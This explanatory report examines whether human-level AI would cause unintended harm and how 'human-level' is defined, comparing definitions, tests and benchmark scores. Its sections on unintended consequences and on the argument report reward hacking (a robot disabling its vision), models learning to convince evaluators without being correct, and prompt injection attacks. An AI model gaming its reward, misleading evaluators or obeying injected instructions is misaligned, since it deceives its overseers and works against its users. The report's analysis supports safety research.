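# Would an AI with human-level intelligence cause bad unintended consequences, and what does "human-level" mean?

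## The claim and the terms it uses

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches humans on some stated set of tasks. Scientists have argued since the 1950s over whether such a machine would be dangerous even if the people using it meant well. This report examines the claim that human-level AI would probably cause serious harm that nobody intended. Nobody can judge that claim as it stands, because "human-level", "probably" and "serious harm" can each mean very different things.

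"Human-level" is the loosest of these terms. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence* gives a strong sense, in which the AI matches people at every mental skill, and a weak sense, in which strengths may make up for weaknesses. AISafety.info points out that an AI that only just meets the strong sense, having caught up with people at its worst skill, will probably be far ahead of them at others. The meaning also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, assumes a system that equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks; many writers use it to mean human-level AI.) Some of the best-known arguments concern even more capable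 AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* assumes AI at least as capable as any human at nearly everything and substantially better at some things. Such an argument may not apply to an AI about as capable as an ordinary office worker.

The probability of harm is well defined only for a given event, period and set of precautions. Suppose that 10,000 systems are at work and that each has, independently, a one-in-10,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year. The chance that at least one does so is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%. Real systems are not independent, since many run on the same underlying model and may fail in the same way at the same time. A year without serious harm is therefore more likely than this calculation implies, but more systems may cause harm together in a bad year. Precautions matter as much as the number of systems. AI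 Impacts' argument describes what happens if people make no special effort to prevent disaster, so it helps in deciding whether to make that effort but doesn't forecast what happens if they do. According to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a United Nations panel of scientists saw no guarantee that increasingly capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. That would be true even if the risk were one in a thousand, so it supports saying that such harm is possible but not that it is probable.

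Current AI systems already cause some harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a made-up reduced fare for bereaved passengers and legal briefs that cite made-up precedents. If those count as bad enough, the claim is already true and not very interesting. Shah and colleagues set the threshold much higher, at incidents that significantly harm humanity as a whole. Regional blackouts and ruined companies fall between the two. Someone could reasonably believe that a human-level AI would cause harms like these but not harm to humanity as a whole.

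### Four kinds of unintended consequence

An unintended consequence is a result that neither the developer nor the user wanted. It can come about in four ways:

- Plain error, where the system lacks some fact or skill. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a power grid, does not know that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it.
- Side effect, where the system does the task and damages something the task left out. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
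- Faithful pursuit of a wrong objective, where the system achieves what its makers specified and they specified the wrong thing. The same robot, rewarded for finding no mess, disables its own vision.
- Harm from many systems together, where no single system is at fault. Several AI agents each take a sensible share of a common resource for their own users, and between them exhaust it.

Better knowledge would have saved the power line but not necessarily the vase, because the robot's objective gives the vase no weight. A cleverer robot might also find the trick with its vision sooner. So we should expect plain errors, more than the other failures, to decrease as systems improve. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely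 unlikely. They add that severe harm is a very high bar, so their reasoning is less reassuring about harm on the scale of a blackout.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system aims at or tends to do and what its developers or users intend. Shah and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for cases where a system causes harm that it in some sense knows its developer did not intend.

Real accidents do not always fit one category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared a jerky ride would make the car look worse than its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural because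 they lie in the incentives around a technology, so replacing one engineer or component might not reduce the danger much.

Misuse is different from all four because somebody intends the harm, as when a hacker uses an AI to attack a hospital. Some cases are less clear. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an AI that reads the page follows them against its user's wishes. This is also misuse, because the attacker wanted the harm even though the user didn't.

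Separating accidents from misuse matters in practice because measures that prevent accidents can make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what its user intends will also do what a malicious user intends. They also argue that this tradeoff is avoidable in principle.

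### Models, training by reward and agents

Most of the systems in today's debate are built on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct piece more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can produce fluent prose and working code. Nobody writes the rules it uses to do this, and developers cannot fully predict how it will behave.

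A later stage trains by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer. A person, or an automatic check such as a test of whether the code runs, gives the answer a score. The algorithm then changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats. If $R(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to request $x$, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average score as high as possible:

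$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)], \quad \text{with } y \text{ drawn from the model with weights } \theta.$$

"Reward" here is only a number in a calculation and does not imply pleasure. The formula reflects what people wanted only as far as $R$ captures it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

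On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers wrap it in software that treats some of that text as commands. The software runs a command, such as opening a page or editing a file, feeds the result back to the model, and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the task is done. A person can ignore bad advice from a model, but an agent may delete a file before anyone has read the model's output.

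### Wiener's warning and Good's machine

The worry is much older than these systems. In the nineteenth century, the writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines might come to control mankind. In 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closest to the present claim. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. He argued that a machine can exceed its designer's limits, and that because it works fast, people may understand what it is doing only after it has finished.

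Wiener's example was a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's more serious example was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

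No machine in the bottle factory is as intelligent as a human. Wiener recognized that machines that in no way surpass human intelligence may still surpass people at particular tasks. The disaster comes from a wrong purpose, speed, and people having no way to step in, and a machine could combine all three at almost any level of intelligence.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous checkers program at IBM, replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*), that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show come from its programmer. This doesn't answer Wiener, because the factory could ruin its owner without having a will. Samuel also argued that a machine only follows rules a programmer has specified, which was a fair description of most software in 1960 but is a poor description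 of a language model.

The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good favoured building such a machine, and the paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building one early. It calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit that condition, though Gizmodo includes it. Good's machine is far above human level, but the idea bears indirectly on the present claim because an AI that only matched human engineers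 at designing AI might soon surpass them.

### The argument in steps

Put together, and restated for human-level systems, the case for the claim runs as follows.

1. People will build human-level AI systems and give them real tasks, with the means to act.
2. The objectives of those systems will be imperfect versions of what people want.
3. A system's understanding of what people want will not, by itself, correct its objective.
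4. The system's ability will make the resulting errors matter.
5. People will not catch the harm in time.

The premise about building and deployment is probably the least doubtful of these, since companies already sell agents and have strong reasons to sell better ones. It could still be partly wrong, because people might confine the most capable systems to giving advice, or find that the useful ones pursue goals only weakly. AI Impacts compares such systems to a horse, which has some goals of its own and is plausibly worth more than a horse that pursued one outcome regardless of the consequences.

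Objectives can go wrong in two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as with the robot and its vision, or they may reward the right thing and still get a system that has learned something else. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. But an imperfect objective need not be disastrous, since humans differ in their values too, and training might bring an AI's aims well within the range of those differences.

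The premise about understanding is the main difference between human-level AI and a bottle factory. A system with human understanding would know that the owner did not want the bottles. Whether that knowledge affects what it does depends on what training rewarded. Understanding people's real wishes helps the system serve them if training rewarded answers that did so, but helps it impress the evaluator if training rewarded whatever was impressive. Early evidence in Bengio and colleagues' review suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback.

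The word "human-level" weakens the argument most on the question of ability. A single AI as capable as one competent person would have about as much power as that person, and it would face people equipped with the best available technology, including other AI systems. AI Impacts also notes that the argument seems to apply to corporations, which are more capable than any individual and have not ended the world. Defenders have to reply that an AI can run fast and in many copies, so its power isn't limited to that of one person.

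Whether people would catch the harm in time depends heavily on where they deploy the system. Bengio and colleagues point to the importance of the processes it is used in, the channels through which it can act, and the permissions it holds. People choose all of these, so the same model might be harmless in an office and dangerous in a power company's control room. Shah and colleagues recommend staged deployment and automatic checks on an AI's actions to contain mistakes. But the UN (2026), announcing its scientific panel's first report, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

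Each step can fail separately, and the conclusion needs all five. Its probability by this route is therefore a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier steps hold:

$$P = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times P(4\mid 1,2,3)\times P(5\mid 1,2,3,4).$$

If each step has a 95% probability, the product is about 77%. At 80% it is about 33%, and at 50% it is 3%. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies the same method to a longer and more extreme argument, with six premises that end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and estimates a probability of roughly 5% by 2070. The figure for lesser harms would have to be at least as high, since they require less to go wrong. Some of them do not need every step in the chain. For example, an agent that overloads a power line through ignorance can black out a region even if its objective was exactly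 what its developers wanted.

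## What "human-level" could mean

A common definition of human-level AI is a system that can do every intellectual task a human can. Applying this definition requires choosing which humans to compare the system with, which tasks to count, how much money and time the system may use, and what tools each side may have. Depending on these choices, "human-level" can describe systems with very different abilities to cause harm.

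The definition doesn't specify how the system thinks. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well as ours by any means. So a human-level AI could do a job as well as a person without sharing the unstated assumptions people rely on whenever they give each other loose instructions.

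### Which human

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped popularize the term AGI, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do (Google DeepMind podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, 2025). A lower bar would include AIs that fail at things we expect of almost anybody, and a much higher one would exclude many people we regard as generally intelligent. Legg reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, so his forecast for "human-level" AI shifts by years depending on which humans are the standard.

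Other researchers prefer an educated comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real situations call for knowledge that people usually develop through schooling. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a well-educated individual, not with the combined knowledge of all such individuals. They call this human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI, which would combine skills that no single person has, such as those of a tax lawyer, a surgeon and a chip designer.

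*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that the world's population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so using it as the standard may make "human-level" easier for an AI to reach. But education doesn't raise every ability. The same paper suggests that students who take the international PISA school tests may be above the world average at monitoring their own thinking and below it in customary knowledge. Changing the comparison group can therefore make "human-level" harder to reach for one skill and easier for another.

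At the high end, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system at or above top expert level in essentially all human cognitive tasks. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of combined into one person. He acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats parity with the combined intellect of all humanity as a separate, later milestone (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

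Chess shows how far apart humans can be. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results: someone rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

points per game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and the highest human rating on record at 2882. By the formula, the average player would take about one point from the record holder in 2,850 games. Computers reached the beginner's rating by 1957 and passed the best human rating in 2006, so they spent about 49 years inside the human range. They took over 30 years to cross the range in Go, according to AI Impacts, but only three to go from untrained to trained human level at classifying a standard set of images.

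Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, inferred from the board games that general AI would take some time to get from the least skilled paid work to AI research. But Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, also gave reasons the pattern might not carry over. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while a very rough calculation suggested that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. One reader replied that the best chess players are also the best trained, so the wide range in chess may be weak evidence about the range of general intelligence. Legg's three to six years is much shorter than the decades that chess took, but it is long enough for people to deploy many systems that match a typical adult and fall well short of an expert.

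### Which tasks

"Every intellectual task" is too strict for most purposes. For example, AI cannot fully compete for a waiter's job if a few diners insist on a human, but this makes little difference (AI Impacts, 2014). A looser definition has to specify how much worse than a human's work an AI's work can be. Suppose that machines replace all hairdressers and give haircuts that are far cheaper and slightly worse. If the slightly worse haircut disqualifies them, AI might take every job in the economy without ever becoming "human-level".

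Many definitions count only some tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes several in current use. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", a phrase that doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". A stricter definition requires the AI to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Another covers only scientific research, from forming a hypothesis to running the experiment.

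An AI could meet the "most" standard while failing at 49% of the tasks, and those might include noticing that an instruction will hurt somebody. In the podcast, the interviewer Hannah Fry raised the possibility of an AI becoming good at chemical engineering before ethics. Legg replied that an AI may be superhuman in some areas and fragile in others, and that people who don't know which is which will not understand the risks.

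A definition can also be deliberately narrow. AI Impacts mentions that people sometimes call an AI human-level when it matches humans at AI research. Such a system might be very bad at legal work and still start the runaway improvement that Good described. But Legg considers the test of whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million too narrow. A trading program might pass it without being able to do anything else, and many people would fail it.

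A definition of "human-level" can also include or exclude physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure mental ability rather than hardware. An AI that met their definition might be able to operate a power company's software but not repair a fallen line. This limits what it could do directly, though it could still give bad instructions to repair crews.

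Finally, an AI may already be able to do a task or may only be able to learn it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI partly by this distinction. Employers don't expect new employees to know everything on the first day, but do expect them to learn. An AI that could do every task on a fixed list but learned little from experience would pass a test based on that list, yet be prone to plain errors whenever the job changed.

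### At what cost, at what speed and with what tools

AI Impacts distinguishes human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost. In the first sense, a system counts if it can reproduce what a human does, even if it costs $10 billion a year and works very slowly. In the second, it must be as cheap as a human and usable in the same situations.

The human-cost sense suits questions about the whole economy: whether AI will replace workers, whether growth will become very fast, and whether ordinary AI development will speed up into an intelligence explosion. The any-cost sense suits questions about how people will react to human-level AI, and whether such an AI would use illicit means to get resources and cause destruction. A single very expensive system could be enough to cause such destruction, and high running costs would limit it less if it took computing power without paying for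 it.

For everyday accidents, cost matters mainly because it affects how many systems people run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends 10 billion dollars a year on AI, and that each system has the same independent one-in-10,000 yearly risk of causing serious harm as before. If a human-level system costs 10 billion dollars a year, the company runs one, and the chance of serious harm that year is 0.01%. If a system costs 50,000 dollars a year, the company runs 200,000, and the chance that at least one causes serious harm is very close to 100%.

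Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, notes that human-level AI at any cost could plausibly arrive years before human-level AI at human cost, yet people often imagine both arriving together. AI Impacts observed that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short gap. But some do cost more, and an early human-level system might also be much slower than a person. AI Impacts concluded that nobody could usefully estimate the delay. Cost estimates also leave open whether the system must be on sale or whether a single laboratory prototype counts.

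How an AI compares with people depends partly on the tools each can use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving both the same instructions and the same access to external tools. This is a fair test of ability, but it may not match real use, where an AI agent might have a search engine, a company's database and permission to run programs. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that individual humans are very far from general intelligence, and that humans with computers, or in organizations, come closer to it. An AI that beats an unaided person might therefore lose to an ordinary company. The comparison with a company matters more for judging whether people could stop an AI from doing damage.

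### At least human-level at everything

Grace argued that an AI that is "human-level" in the strong sense would be far better than people at many skills, because its skills may develop independently and at different rates. A "human-level" AI built in 2015, for example, would have been much better than any human at arithmetic. Grace thought such an AI would be what we usually call extremely superhuman, although the phrase "human-level" suggests a machine that competes with people on equal terms.

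The point is easy to put in symbols. If skill $i$ reaches human level in year $t_i$, the AI meets the definition only in the year the slowest skill gets there:

$$T = \max_i t_i.$$

Suppose also that each skill doubles every year after it reaches human level. Then in year $T$ its level, as a multiple of human ability, is

$$L_i(T) = 2^{\,T-t_i}.$$

Here is an example with five skills and invented dates.

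| Skill | Year it reaches human level | Level in 2025 | Level in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 8 | 256 |
| B | 2024 | 2 | 64 |
| C | 2025 | 1 | 32 |
| D | 2027 | below 1 | 8 |
| E | 2030 | below 1 | 1 |

The AI doesn't reach human level at every skill until 2030, and by then it is far above human level at all of them except E. If the definition required human level at only most of the skills, the AI would have met it in 2025.

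A single number for each skill is a simplification. "256 times human" makes sense for the speed of arithmetic but not for tact, and some skills have a ceiling. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, for example. The yearly doubling is also arbitrary. The overshoot depends on how far apart in time the skills reach human level, and it could be small if one training method improved them all together. But unless every skill reaches human level at the same time or stops improving once it gets there, the AI will already be better than humans at some skills when the last one reaches human level.

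The fact that we live safely among billions of humans is reassuring only about an AI at level 1 in every row of the table, and developers may never build one. AI Impacts also warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any AI technically qualifies. Whether this makes the years before 2030 more or less dangerous depends on what skill E is. If E is long-term planning, the system of 2029 may be too disorganized to do much damage, but if E is a sense of what people would object to, the system would be very capable and have poor judgement.

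### Competitive with a human

In the weak sense, an AI is human-level if it can compete with a human overall, even if its strengths have to make up for weaknesses. AI Impacts mostly rejects this sense as too hard to define meaningfully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that measure a microscope might be "super-human". A machine can be worth as much as a person without having agency or any tendency to put people out of work and shape the future.

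How we weigh strengths against weaknesses is also arbitrary. Suppose a human scores 1 on every skill, and an AI scores 4 at programming and 0.25 at judging people. The AI is superhuman by its ordinary average (about 2.1), human-level by its geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together, which is exactly 1), and subhuman by its worst skill (0.25). Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more generally that any formula for turning many abilities into one score will have a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

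The easiest way around the problem is to keep the whole capability profile, meaning the system's level on each separate skill. AI safety writers sometimes grade a system within one field, using a ladder like this:

| Grade | Meaning within one field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators can't | Chess programs against a master, 1966 |
| Infrahuman | Weaker overall, with occasional surprising moves | Chess programs, 1986 |
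| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | A home chess computer against a strong amateur, 1991 |
| High-human | Matches exceptional people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess, 2006 |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Chess, around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Wins by an enormous margin, or in ways people don't understand | First signs in Go, 2017 |
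| Optimal | Plays perfectly | Checkers, 2007 |

Systems don't always reach these levels in this order. A program with unusual weaknesses might shock the best human players yet occasionally make a move they can see is wrong.

The ladder is useful for thinking about accidents because some dangers begin below human level and others well above it. An infrahuman system is worse than its operators overall but can still surprise them with a tactic, so it might find a harmful shortcut that none of them had considered. Once a system is par-human at some skill, people can no longer assume that a safeguard will hold just because it would stop a typical person with that skill. An efficient system sees every opportunity that a human would see, including the ones its operators hoped it would overlook.

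### Whether the concept makes sense at all

Some researchers think better definitions can't fix the concept of "human-level" AI. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that there is no fixed "human" to compare an AI with, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools. Majumdar also argues that humans don't have general intelligence, because they routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and their abilities fit the surroundings they grew up in.

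Majumdar then gives a mathematical version of the argument. Whether an agent $A$ counts as AGI depends on four other things: the set of possible tasks $\mathcal{T}$, how often each task comes up $\mu$, the method of scoring $\Pi$, and the resources allowed $B$. One of the paper's measures of generality is the agent's average score over the tasks it meets:

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\,[\Pi(\tau,A;B)].$$

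Suppose an AI scores 0.9 at drafting letters and 0.2 at planning experiments, and the pass mark is 0.6. In an office where 80% of the work is letters and the rest is experiments, it averages 0.76 and passes. In a laboratory where those shares are reversed, the same AI averages 0.34 and fails. Majumdar's proof uses the extreme case, putting all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly.

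Majumdar also argues that a small change in the mix of tasks can make an AI stop meeting the definition. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, then moving 6% of the work to a task the AI can't do is enough. The paper calls the necessary change "arbitrarily small", but its proof needs a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. An AI that had never failed before would still meet the definition after any change under 5%. Still, the argument is a useful warning that a system that passed its tests on one kind of work may be unreliable on slightly different work.

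The mathematics undermines the term "human-level" much less than Majumdar's conclusion suggests. Majumdar calls it a category error to forecast when AGI will arrive without stating the tasks and the scoring, but the same theorems allow a forecast that states both. They show that "human-level" is incomplete without the tasks and scoring, just as "tall" is incomplete until we know whether the subject is a child or a basketball player.

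Goldfeder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and seeing, and those abilities feel easy to us although they are hard to reproduce in machines. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is brilliant compared with other people, but writing software that plays far better is not very difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess and don't notice because they compare themselves only with one another.

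Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That seems right, but it is mostly an objection to the word "general". Even if humans are narrow, we can still ask whether a machine covers the same narrow range. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Nobody could tell whether a system had reached that goal without measuring how well humans do, so their own proposal depends on the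 same comparison. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" a shifting and vague standard, and arguably an unprincipled one, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and nobody uses them as the benchmark. They accept that some systems can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments than others, but they deny that all these abilities fit on one scale. It follows that neither one absurd mistake nor an excellent IQ score is enough to show whether an AI has general intelligence.

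A vague word can still refer to something real. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares humans with falcons and sperm whales. A falcon would drown in the sea and a whale cannot fly, but humans have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales, inside machines they designed. Humans are therefore much more general than either animal, though not universal. The page also compares Deep Blue, which could play only chess, with the Go program AlphaGo, whose methods also worked for chess and Atari games. It acknowledges that nobody has a formal theory of generality. But people could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers, so the lack of a theory is not a strong reason to think that differences in generality are imaginary.

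But a vague term becomes less useful as we get closer to what it describes. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every AI system was narrow, it hardly mattered which of these ideas people meant by the term. Toner argued in 2026 that the best systems now meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. AI's abilities are so uneven that it could meet some definitions long before others. If it had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met them all at about the same time.

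An online post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, made a similar comparison with a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away can easily agree to buy plane tickets, but once there they may argue about whether they meant Brooklyn or Broadway, and which show. The post's title overstates the case, since people can disagree for centuries about something that never comes. One reader made this objection, noting that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like. Toner's argument is stronger because it relies on what current systems can do and not on the disagreement itself. If she is right, anyone who now says that a human-level AI would probably black out a city should say whether they mean Legg's typical person or Aguirre's ten experts in one, and how many copies the power company could afford to run.

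## Tests of human-level intelligence and how current systems score

Researchers have proposed many tests of human-level intelligence. By December 2026, AI systems had passed some of them easily and were still failing others by a wide margin. The results differ so much because some tests measure conversation, others measure individual mental abilities, and others measure work that people would pay for.

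### Conversation

In 1950, Turing proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes of questions.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego ran a version of the game with five-minute conversations. In March 2025 they found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, according to Erika Johnson, who writes for the university. Judges who noticed no difference would have picked the machine about half the time, so these judges did notice a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, and the judges found this character more convincing than the real people.

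A five-minute typed conversation reveals little about whether a machine could learn a new job or manage a project for a month. The game also penalizes some strengths, since a machine that can multiply ten-digit numbers instantly has to hide this to pass as human. GPT-4.5's result is therefore good evidence that a machine can chat like a human but weak evidence about almost all other abilities.

### Universal intelligence

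Shane Legg, whose "minimal AGI" is one of the definitions above, worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a measure that doesn't mention humans at all. In 2007 they defined the intelligence of an agent as its average success in every possible environment, with simple environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, meaning anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Each environment's reward is weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment whose shortest program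 is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. $\Upsilon$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of these weighted rewards over all environments in $E$.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. $K$ also depends on the programming language, and a strange enough choice of language can reverse the ranking of two agents. The formula leaves out how much computing power the agent uses, and the scale has no defined human level. The formula also counts the reward as correct by definition, so the cleaning robot that disabled its own vision to avoid seeing mess would get full credit.

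José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later designed a practical test along similar lines. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes it as measuring how well agents adapt across automatically generated interactive environments, whatever the agents' speed or level of intelligence. The formula is most useful for stating what such tests are meant to estimate, which is whether an agent can do well in an unfamiliar environment.

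### Levels of AGI

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems separately on breadth and performance. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
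| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system can be superhuman at one narrow task, as chess programs are, and still have the lowest level of general ability. "Levels of AGI" rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI and said that no system had yet reached "competent" AGI.

"Levels of AGI" assigns a general system the level it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but leaves the list of tasks for later work. Suppose an AI is at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and worse than an unskilled person on the rest. It is a "virtuoso" if "most" means more than half, but doesn't even qualify as "emerging" if "most" means nine tenths. Current systems are uneven enough that their level could depend on which definition is used.

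### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, specifies the tasks a system must be able to do to count as AGI. The tasks come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the paper gives each of ten abilities a weight of 10%. A system that can do every task scores 100%.

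| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
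| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Many of the items are easy for people. One common-sense question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. One test of long-term memory is whether the AI can keep applying a correction, unprompted, after the user has made it once. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very unusual in a person.

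The total depends on the decision to add the scores up. Let $s_i$ be the fraction of full marks on ability $i$. A more general average is

$$M_p=\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where a smaller $p$ makes weak abilities count for more. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With $p=0.5$ it scores 49%. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5 scores 0 because one of its abilities is 0. A rule that judges a system by its weakest skill also gives 0. By the weakest-skill rule, GPT-5 was no closer to human-level than GPT-4, despite scoring higher on seven of the ten abilities.

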